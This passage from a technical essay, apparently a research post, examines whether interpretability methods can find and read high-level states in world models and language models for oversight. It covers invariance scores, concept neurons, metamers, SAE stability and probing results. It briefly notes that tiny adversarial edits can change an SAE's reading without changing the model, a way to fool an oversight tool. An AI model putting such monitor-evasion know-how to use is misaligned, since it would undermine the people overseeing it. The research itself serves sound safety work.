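The camera unit is harder to filter out. Suppose half the footage came from each of two camera types with slightly different lenses. If none of the alterations swaps the cameras, a unit that tracks the lens stays constant across all versions of a scene and gets a perfect score. Adding a camera swap would fix this, but only if the people designing the test thought to include one.

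The red-light unit shows the opposite error. The light is red in half the scenes, and the unit is 1 when the lamp is red and visible, and 0 otherwise. The lamp covers only a few pixels. If blurring and shifting hide it in 40% of the versions, the unit averages 0.6 in red-light scenes and 0 elsewhere, for a between-scene variance of 0.09. Its within-scene variance is 0.24 in red-light scenes and 0 in the others, or 0.12 on average. The resulting score of 0.43 is hardly better than the brightness unit's. Like the loaded gun in the discussion of natural latents, the red light has little redundancy, and any threshold high enough to exclude the brightness unit by a safe margin would also exclude the red-light unit.

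The score also depends on the number of versions per scene. A unit containing only noise should score 0, but its averages still differ slightly between scenes by chance. With 20 versions its score is near 0.05, while with two it would be about 0.33.

### What the choice of alterations assumes

Dimming an image doesn't affect whether it shows a car approaching, but it does affect whether it seems to be getting dark. Treating dimming as a harmless change therefore means deciding in advance that dusk isn't a concept worth finding. Mirroring an image keeps the car but moves it to the other side of the road and makes the writing on signs unreadable. Shifting the hue can turn a red light orange. Any list of harmless changes involves choices like these, so the test depends on a person's judgement about which differences between scenes matter, even though it needs no labels for the units.

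Researchers could narrow down what a unit represents by scoring each type of alteration separately, though this would still be far from naming the concept. A unit that stays the same when the input is dimmed or blurred but changes when it is mirrored probably has something to do with left and right. One that changes only when the hue is shifted probably concerns colour.

Another choice concerns what to score. The previous section described a model that stores two blends of distance and daylight instead of the two factors themselves. If the lighting changes add a variance of 1.5 to the brightness and leave the distance alone, both stored numbers score 0.57, and neither looks like a high-level state. Scoring weighted sums of units solves this. For a direction $w$ in the latent space, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$ in place of the two variances,

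$$R(w) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_B\, w}{w^\top (\Sigma_B + \Sigma_W)\, w}$$

Researchers can compute the direction with the highest score exactly, using what is essentially Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant from 1936. In this example, that direction recovers the distance with a score of 1. For DreamerV3's 8,192 memory units, each matrix has about 67 million entries, which a computer can handle easily. For Byrnes's 10 million nodes, each matrix would have 100 trillion entries, and researchers would need shortcuts.

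As the theorem about content and style predicts, the search finds robust directions but doesn't separate them from one another. If a car unit and an independent pedestrian unit each have variances of 0.25 and 0.01, each scores 0.96. Their sum has variances of 0.50 and 0.02, so it also scores 0.96.

### Neurons that respond to one person

Forch has a brain-like world model in mind, so we can ask whether brains contain states that would pass. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar test on eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and later showed three to eight different views of each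 person or thing in those pictures, varying the clothing, size and viewpoint as much as they could.

The electrodes picked up 993 units, meaning single neurons or small groups of neurons whose signals the equipment couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. The best-known unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that it fired for none of the 80 pictures of other subjects. Another unit fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not for other people in the Catwoman costume.

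The response to a written name is the most impressive result, because a photograph and a string of letters share no visual detail that could explain why a neuron responds to both. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both, although the team didn't show names in every session. Later experiments added speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. A comparable test of a world model would present one situation through different senses, such as an ambulance that the system sees in one clip and only hears in another.

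Quian Quiroga and colleagues also scored their neurons in two ways. An analysis of variance picked out 49 units by comparing variation between people with variation within pictures of the same person. This method cannot distinguish a neuron that fires for one person from one that fires at a different rate for each of a dozen people. For their main analysis, they therefore tested whether the responses to one subject's pictures stood out from the responses to all the others, and required the result to beat 99 random groupings of the pictures. The score above has the same limitation as the analysis of variance because it makes the same kind of comparison. In the driving example, a unit with a score of 0.96 might indicate that a car is present, or it might take a different value for each kind of vehicle.

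Even a selective neuron is hard to label. The Aniston neuron did not fire when she appeared beside Brad Pitt, but according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The team treated these as one subject because the patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house. With an unlabelled world model, researchers have no patient to ask about such a mistake. The threshold for invariance was also not very strict, since *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 paper, includes a unit that counted as invariant to the basketball player Kobe Bryant although it also responded to other images.

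Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each neuron stands for one thing. A session lasted about half an hour and could cover only a tiny part of what a patient knows. If the team could find a picture that made a given neuron fire in so short a time, the neuron probably responds to other things too.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since questioned what some of these neurons represent. In a larger study, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, they recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients over four experiments. In the main experiment, patients looked at 500 photographs, ten each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people. Only 53 responded to a single person, and the other 102 responded to about two and a half people on average.

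The team then used a face-recognition network to place the 500 photographs on a map where similar faces lie close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people who activated the neuron fell in one region of the map. These people shared a mix of traits such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. The team also asked patients how closely they associated the celebrities with one another. Of the 62 neurons classified by both appearance and association, 16 followed appearance alone, 6 association alone, 21 both and 19 neither.

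A look-alike neuron responds to ten different photographs of the same actor, so it would pass a perturbation test that varied the photograph. A researcher who had shown it only one of the faces it prefers would wrongly label it with that actor's name. Rey, Gori and colleagues had argued in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in this part of the brain tend to carry no sensory detail. Hernan Rey is an author of both papers, and the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Cao and colleagues regard the look-alike neurons as a bridge between the two kinds of representation. For the mapping problem, the brain data give some reason to expect robust, selective states, but also reason to doubt the labels that people would first put on them.

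### Inputs that a network treats as equal and people do not

A perturbation test alters inputs in ways that people consider harmless, so it cannot reveal whether a network also ignores differences that people would consider enormous. To find such differences, researchers construct metamers, which *MAME* describes as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers for ten networks that recognise objects and two that recognise spoken words. They recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed a natural image. They then adjusted the pixels of a pure noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave the adjusted noise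 the same label as the original. People then sorted these images into 16 categories.

People did well on images matched at early stages, but they were close to guessing on images matched at the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with sounds, and with four networks that learned without labels by treating different crops of the same picture as alike, so the mismatch does not come from training on human categories. This matters here because world models also learn without labels.

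Robustness didn't guarantee a human-like grouping of inputs. Training a network to resist misleading changes to its images made its metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. But across 25 networks trained in this way, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of one network were also about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

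So a unit can score 0.96 across every sensible alteration of a driving scene and still activate for a patch of static. This is a reason not to take for granted Forch's expectation that the model would be aligned with the human mind. How far this applies to world models is less certain. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct its input from the latent state, so it can't discard as much information as a classifier can, and its metamers would probably look more like the original scene. World models without a decoder don't have this constraint.

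Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so many of the odd invariances seem to be specific to one network. Researchers could train several world models, build metamers for each, and distrust a state when the other models don't treat its metamers as matching the original input.

### Plateaus inside language models

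Researchers can also perturb a network's internal activity directly to see whether the later layers absorb the change. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took a language model's vector for the last word of a prompt after the first layer and moved it in a straight line towards the vector for another prompt. At 50 points along the way, they measured how far the model's final internal state had shifted.

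For two prompts about a house at the end of a street, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. When the prompts ended in near-synonyms, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed gradually, which the team took to mean that both lay in the same stable region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and after more training. Untrained models had no plateaus. The team saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

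This gives some support to Forch's idea, because training seems to divide a model's possible situations into groups, and perturbation finds the borders between them without labels. But the groups needn't be high-level concepts. For example, "was very" and "was in" describe the same house but differ in which word is likely to come next.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in more detail in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They rotated an activity vector through a full circle, passed the circle through several layers, and observed where neighbouring points drew together and where they spread apart. A barrier, meaning a stretch where small changes grew quickly, usually separated two activity vectors from real text. Artificial vectors with matching statistics mostly shared a single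 basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In one Llama model, answers that refused a request fell into one basin and answers that complied fell into another. But the team started with requests that people had already sorted into harmful and harmless, and used that sorting to name the basins the method found.

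A study of particular directions complicates the picture, since there the concepts stand out by being *less* robust. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built directions for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth and various languages, from sets of matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned an early activity vector towards one concept, or towards a mixture of two, until the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two concepts at that point, each measured relative to the amount that suffices alone, the crossing points lie on the curve

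$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

When $p = 2$ the curve is a circle, so a mixture of the two concepts has to go as far as either concept alone before the network reacts. When $p$ is larger the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture has to go further. The median $p$ was 2.30 for 318 pairs of concepts, against about 2.0 for random directions and other controls. The effect held in six models but is small, since at $p = 2.3$ an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure concept. In a small artificial network whose true features the researchers knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they turned the directions away from those features. The language-model figures may therefore be low because the concept directions are imperfect.

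This is compatible with Forch's test, in which researchers change the scene and look for states that stay the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead changed the state and looked for an effect. A good state for "a car is approaching" should pass both tests, staying the same when the lighting changes and having an effect when someone changes it. However, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for features without labels by looking for the directions with the highest $p$, many of the directions they found did not behave like features. They describe a high $p$ as necessary but not sufficient, and call those experiments preliminary. They also acknowledge that plateaus may be unrelated to error correction.

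### How sets of SAE features shift

The closest thing to Forch's test on a large language model is to alter the text and record which SAE features stay active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the result with a concept overlap ratio. If $I_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features for text $x$, then

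$$\text{overlap}(x, x') = \frac{|I_k(x) \cap I_k(x')|}{k}$$

If 60 features are active and 42 of them are still among the top 60 after the change, the overlap is 0.70. The measure assumes, as the paper states openly, that a small edit makes a small difference to the meaning. That seems fair for most edits, but changing "the light is red" to "the light is green" replaces one word and reverses what a driver should do, so the features should shift a lot.

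To test the effect of harmless edits, the team had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the top features remained, depending on the model and the SAE. For comparison, the team had chosen pairs of unrelated texts whose top features overlapped by less than 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. Larger dictionaries, which give a finer-grained map, were slightly less stable. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the overlap was 71.5% with 16,000 features and 68.7% with 131,000.

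Individual features were more stable. Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off any of the five most active features in a text. Most of the changes must therefore occur among less active features, and a map restricted to the strongest features would be more stable than a complete one. (The five least active features never switched on either, but many of those are probably dead, like the unit that never changes.) Li and colleagues also found that tiny edits designed to mislead an SAE can change its reading while barely affecting the underlying model, which is a serious weakness in a tool for oversight.

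Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the active features unchanged. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead changed the meaning in a controlled way, by adding adjectives to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active while some for "yellow" also become active. The team built 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the features active on the noun before and after. Typically 20% to 60% of the original features disappeared, and more were lost with each added adjective. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

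SAEs did better when the team trained them on artificial activity made from known features. If the SAE was large enough, the set for two combined features was mostly the union of the sets for each feature alone. Real language models must differ from this artificial setting in some important way, but the team couldn't say exactly how. Interference between features seems too weak to explain the losses. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" replaces a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features at much the same rate.

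In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, mostly on the noun itself, so an overseer who read several layers together would miss less than one who read a single layer. Part of the instability may come from the SAE rather than the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that replacing a model's activity with the SAE's copy disturbs the output more than a random error of the same size, so the copy leaves out something the model uses.

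One result supports Forch. Bolik and colleagues had an automatic system describe the features and score how well each description predicted when the feature was active. Features that survived the added adjective scored slightly higher than those that vanished. The team calls this weak evidence, but it fits the idea that robust states are easier to put into words.

SAEs are less useful for testing Forch's claim that far fewer than a hundred high-level states are active at once. The SAEs that Bolik and colleagues used for Google's Gemma 3 models average roughly 10 to 20, 30 to 60 or 60 to 150 active features, depending on the version. The developers chose those ranges before training, so counting active features mostly recovers their choice.

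### How much a ranking would help

These experiments did not run the test on a planner's world model, so its error rates there are unknown. But even a poor filter could save a lot of work. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million nodes in Byrnes's network stand for high-level concepts, and that the test passes 90% of those and 1% of everything else. It would produce 9,000 correct candidates and 99,900 false ones. Only one candidate in twelve would be correct, but at a minute per candidate, one person could check the whole list in about 1,800 hours, or less than a year of full-time work. Checking all 10 million nodes at that rate would take 83 years.

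The filter would discard 1,000 concepts, and a disproportionate share of them would be states like the red light. An overseer would therefore need another way to look for the discarded concepts that bear on safety. The estimate of one minute per candidate is also optimistic, given how long neuroscientists have studied the Aniston neuron.

Ranking high on the list doesn't show that a planner uses a state, and neither does a successful probe. For example, DreamerV3 might keep a robust state for the colour of the sky only because it has to reconstruct its input images.

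The score also doesn't identify the concept a unit represents. If one unit for cars and another for pedestrians both score 0.96, researchers need to compare them with facts about the scenes to tell which is which. A simulator provides these facts for every frame, including the position of every car and the colour of every light, so researchers can check each candidate directly.

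## Decoding known facts from small world models

Most of what we know about the contents of small world models comes from probes, with a simulator supplying the correct answers, usually in games or simulated robot tasks.

### How a probing experiment works

Researchers first freeze the world model, so that training the probe can't change it. They run the model on fresh episodes and record the latent state at every step, together with the true value of some fact, such as the angle of a pole. The probe trains on most of the episodes and faces a test on the rest. Each episode has to fall entirely on one side of that split, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe could score well just by memorising them. For a fact that is a number, the usual score is

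$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ is the probe's guess and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. One that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Researchers use both linear probes, such as ridge regression, and nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks that can also recover facts the model encodes nonlinearly. The choice of probe can change which model scores better. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents LeWM, a JEPA that learns from pixels, and uses probes on a block-pushing task as its first measure of physical understanding. When *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compared LeWM with a new variant on the same task, LeWM did better on the block's angle with a linear probe but worse with a nonlinear one.

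A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. One control trains the probe on shuffled answers, pairing each latent state with the answer from some other moment, to show how large the errors are when there is nothing to learn. Another trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights.

A probe can sometimes recover a fact from the untrained copy as well as from the trained model. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained a model on recordings of a real robot arm, including camera images, the arm's position and the force at its wrist. A probe recovered the current force with an $R^2$ of 0.88 from the trained model and 0.91 from the untrained network. Force was one of the inputs, and even random weights preserve much of the input. Training helped with the force 0.4 seconds later, where the trained model scored 0.47 and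 the untrained network 0.38.

A probe can also rely on a shortcut in the data. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), linear probes for an object's direction of motion scored 98.8% on V-JEPA, a video model, and 97.4% on SigLIP, an encoder for still images. The SigLIP probe scored so high because the object's starting position predicted its direction.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) made much of this method familiar through the board game Othello. The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of legal moves. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board, but after training, the model's top guess for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The team trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy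 of the model. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, against about 26% on the untrained copy, so the probe's own computation could not alone explain its accuracy.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the same network does represent the board linearly. Li and colleagues had probed for "black versus white", but according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the network's natural distinction is often "mine versus theirs". If ownership is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and turn is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can recover either number but not their product, so a linear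 probe for colour fails on a network where a linear probe for ownership succeeds.

### Three agents on three simple tasks

Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, but in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider studied agents that use a world model to control something. They wanted to know whether an agent that does well at its task has a world model that matches the world, and began by defining what counts as a match.

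Let $T(s, a)$ be the true next state of the environment after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\phi(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. The world model's own prediction, made entirely in latent space, is $\hat T$. The world model is faithful if two conditions hold:

1. $\hat T(\phi(s), a) = \phi(T(s, a))$ for every state and action. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens.
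2. $\phi$ is injective, meaning that it never gives two different states of the environment the same latent state.

The second condition excludes models that meet the first by discarding information. A model that encoded only the length of a pole would meet the first condition perfectly, because the length never changes, but it would be useless for balancing the pole.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start the world model at the beginning of a recorded episode, feed it the recorded actions, and let it run for $H$ steps without further input. They compare the predicted latent state $\hat z$ with the latent state $z$ that the encoder produces from the real observations up to that step. The score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is an $R^2$ that covers every episode $e$ and every latent coordinate $j$:

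$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{e} \big(z^{(j)}_{e,H} - \hat z^{(j)}_{e,H}\big)^2}{\sum_{j}\sum_{e} \big(z^{(j)}_{e,H} - \bar z^{(j)}_{H}\big)^2}$$

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. DreamerV3 draws its predicted states at random, so the researchers averaged 500 of its rollouts from the same starting point. They checked the second condition with probes, which can support it but not prove it.

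The three tasks were deliberately easy. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright and balances it, in CartPole it does the same by moving a cart beneath the pole, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a small target. Three to six numbers fully describe the state of each task. The agents were DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. LeWM learns without rewards and needs a separate planner afterwards. One version of each agent trained on images and another on the true state, with four copies of each version per task, making 72 models. The test data were 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

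The probes did well on positions. In most conditions, their error was between 0% and 7% of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers. Velocities were harder, with errors from 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did clearly worse than those trained on the true state. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a model has to work out velocity from several. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider limited TD-MPC2 and LeWM to one image at a time on CartPole, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the control.

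They also trained versions that received the true velocity along with the image. These are some of the CartPole results:

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
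| LeWM, one image plus true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

The fourth row is the worrying one. A probe can read the velocity almost perfectly, and the agent earns nearly as much reward as the version with the true state, yet after 30 steps its rollout is barely better than guessing the average. An agent that replans after every action never relies on a prediction 30 steps old. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for errors in the world model. LeWM, which has no such networks, mostly failed to swing the pole up. Its rollouts were excellent at 30 steps, but the swing-up takes longer than that.

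The probes also did not reveal which rollouts would go wrong. With ordinary images as input, the velocity errors on CartPole were similar, at 9.5% for DreamerV3, 11.5% for TD-MPC2 and 10.2% for LeWM, but their LRC after 10 steps was 63.8%, 29.6% and 96.7%. A test without a learned model shows how this can happen. A planner used the real CartPole simulator as its world model, with noise corrupting the simulator's predictions. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly at every noise level, because the noise affected only the predictions, but the reward fell along with LRC.

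LRC gives more weight to latent coordinates that vary more, so its scores aren't strictly comparable between models with different coordinates. The random test episodes also favour LeWM, since half of its training data came from the same random policy. But TD-MPC2 with the true state reached 83.4% on the same episodes, so unfamiliar actions can't fully explain why the image version reached only 5%. When the researchers decoded the CartPole rollouts into angles and positions, all three agents' predictions from images diverged from the true path within 30 steps.

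The summary's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics seems too strong for LeWM with the true state, which tracked CartPole almost perfectly and earned 757. The claim fits the image versions better, and a planner in the real world will nearly always have to work from something like images. Part of the difficulty is the form of the input. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the true state with invertible layers, which keep all the information, LeWM still solved CartPole with one layer but failed with two. Its error in decoding positions rose only from about 0.5% to just over 1.5%, which most readers of a probing study would ignore.

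*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that long rollouts go wrong because world models tend to extend the motion already under way instead of computing how forces will change it. This is more specific than the usual explanation, which is that small errors compound.

### The ball in Pong

Atari games are more complex, and the correct answers can be read from the console's memory. Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. IRIS compresses a frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually removes it.

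Linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes reached 0.91 for both. The vertical position was harder to recover, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 or less. In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the screen, linear probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball. The probes recovered the paddle and the game score in Breakout almost perfectly, but so did the same probe when Zhang trained it on raw pixels, without any world model. The raw-pixel probe failed on the ball, so only the ball results are informative about the models.

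Zhang's untrained control is less convincing. It scored about −1.2 on everything, including the paddle, which is clearly visible in the pixels. A score so far below zero suggests that the probe overfitted its training frames, so the score probably doesn't show what an untrained network contains. In IRIS, the part that compresses the image already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The transformer, which does the predicting, added only 0.02, so the probe may mostly be measuring how well IRIS stores a picture.

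DIAMOND has a linear score of 0.98 for the ball, but a new policy trained inside its world model played Pong much worse than its original policy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and three other agents, froze each world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where results run from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's original policy averaged 19.7 and its new one −9.6. The average for STORM, another of the agents, fell from 18.7 to −21.0, the worst possible result, and DreamerV3's fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for STORM.

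The team also had a separately trained Pong player choose the actions while each frozen model generated the frames. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight, and in one DIAMOND rollout the player's paddle disappeared. The rollouts had looked fine when each agent's own policy chose the actions. Lu and colleagues suspect that these world models need to be accurate only for behaviour close to the current policy's, because they keep learning as the policy changes. Their test of this idea gave mixed results, and they trained only one copy of each agent. Still, these failures are a problem for Forch's plan to run a policy forward in a world model that developers have kept and frozen, because the world model may never have trained with that policy.

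The ball covers very few pixels, so losing track of it adds little to a model's training loss. The team added an extra penalty for errors around the ball, which required someone to decide beforehand that the ball mattered. Policies that learned inside four of the five world models then improved, though all still scored far below 21.

### How training targets decide what a probe can read

Tan and colleagues studied the effect of training targets more systematically, in a simulation called PokeWorld. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change from one episode to the next, while its appearance stays the same. A model can learn these properties only from what happens. Drag, for example, shows when the object glides freely, because its speed then decays as

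$$|v(t)| = |v(0)|\, e^{-\gamma t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient. Over a glide of 0.8 seconds, an object with the lowest drag in the simulation keeps 67% of its speed, and one with the highest keeps 4%. Stiffness hardly affects the motion, but it makes the force on the finger rise to a sharper peak.

The world models were JEPAs with about five million parameters, identical except for what they received and what they had to predict. As a yardstick, the team trained a separate network to estimate each property directly from the raw sensor data. If that network can find the mass and the probe can't, then the sensors aren't to blame. These are the $R^2$ scores on stretches that include contact with the object:

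| | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives images, predicts latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Also receives touch and finger motion | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Receives images, also predicts touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Receives and predicts everything | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Separate network on the raw sensor data | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Receiving touch as an input didn't make stiffness easier to decode, but having to predict touch made it decodable, even in a model that never received touch. This is because training keeps a property accessible only if it helps with the predictions that count towards the loss, and stiffness doesn't help to predict where the object will go. The models could have held more information about the properties, since the scores for mass and stiffness rose to 0.73 and 0.92 when the team trained one copy to output all three properties directly.

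This is encouraging for a developer who knows which concepts an overseer will need, because the developer can add them to the training targets. But adding targets can make a concept easier to decode from the model's state without making the model use it well in its forecasts. In another version of PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues added targets that depended directly on the hidden properties. The score for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48. They then had the model predict how far a push would move the object, and compared the effect of mass on its prediction with the effect of mass in the simulator. The ratio of the first effect to the second should be 1, but it rose only from 0.05 to 0.23. The overall error in predicting the effect of the push didn't fall.

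Drag gave the oddest results. A probe could read drag only poorly from the model that received and predicted everything, yet as drag increased, that model's forecasts of a free glide became shorter at 1.04 times the correct rate. A probe read drag almost perfectly from the model with the extra targets, but that model forecast *longer* glides as drag increased. An overseer who trusted the second probe would see the correct drag while the planner used a forecast that reversed its effect.

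### Motion in large video models

These models are all tiny by current standards, and larger ones might be better organised internally. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probes every layer of two families of large video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Neither family chooses actions, so the results are evidence about how large models represent the world but not about planning.

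One test used pairs of videos that were identical until something impossible happened in one of them, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 barely distinguished the two, scoring about 50%. The score jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable jump. Probing only the final layer would therefore underestimate what these models represent.

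For finer measurements, the team rendered 392 short videos of a rolling ball, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. They drew the positions separately for each combination, which should prevent the shortcut in *V-JEPA-LM*. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the one-third mark. A researcher who had probed only for horizontal and vertical velocity would have seen both improve there, and could have missed that speed was available much earlier.

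Information about direction also spread across much of the network. In the early layers, each patch of the image held only part of this information, but after the jump a single patch was often enough to decode direction. Wentworth and Lorell's theory requires this kind of redundancy of a natural latent, and it suggests that direction would still be decodable in a perturbation test that hid part of the frame.

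Unlike the brand of tyre in Byrnes's network, a direction such as "moving left" has no single node in these video models. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed its pattern from the latent states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes could find nothing more. That took 40 to 50 rounds, compared with about 20 for probes that told possible videos from impossible ones. The patterns for the two tasks overlapped no more than random ones would, so the model doesn't seem to reuse its record of direction when it separates possible events from impossible ones. A map of these models would have to list dozens of patterns under one label, and different patterns for different uses of what a person would consider the same physics.

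### What a probe can miss

Researchers choose a probe's targets and can leave out something important. Zhang probed for four facts in each game, but not for the ball's direction, which a player needs. Five numbers describe CartPole completely, but the DreamerV3 that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied had 1,536 numbers in its latent state. Decoding all five perfectly would not show what else the 1,536 hold.

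Researchers can estimate how much of the latent state the known facts leave unexplained by reversing the regression and predicting the state from the facts, as Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero did for their simulated arm. The part that the joint angles didn't explain might be the same angles in a distorted form, or something nobody had asked about. For a driving model, the states most worth a person's time would be those that pass Forch's perturbation test but match no fact on the simulator's list.

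A fact on the list may also play no part in what the system does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on language in which researchers deleted the information that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance fell. The size of the drop need not correlate with the probe's score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many facts about the puzzle were linearly decodable in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but that the computation did not especially depend on the directions the probes had found.

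There is also some evidence that probe accuracy does carry some information about behaviour, at least for the object that a robot has to pick out. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compared two robot models on 515 instructions, which one model followed much better than the other. A linear probe for the object that the instruction referred to averaged 77.5% accuracy on the better model and 51.5% on the other. Instructions with higher probe accuracy also tended to succeed more often, though the paper notes that this association doesn't establish a cause.

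## Changing internal states to find which ones a planner uses

Researchers change a planner's internal states because the planner may make little use of a fact that a probe can read from them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe to predict which box a puzzle-playing network would push next. Its F1 score was 74%, where 100% would mean no false alarms or misses. But when the team edited the network's state so that the probe's prediction switched to a different box, the network's action changed to match in only 5.5% of cases.

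### Steering and patching, step by step

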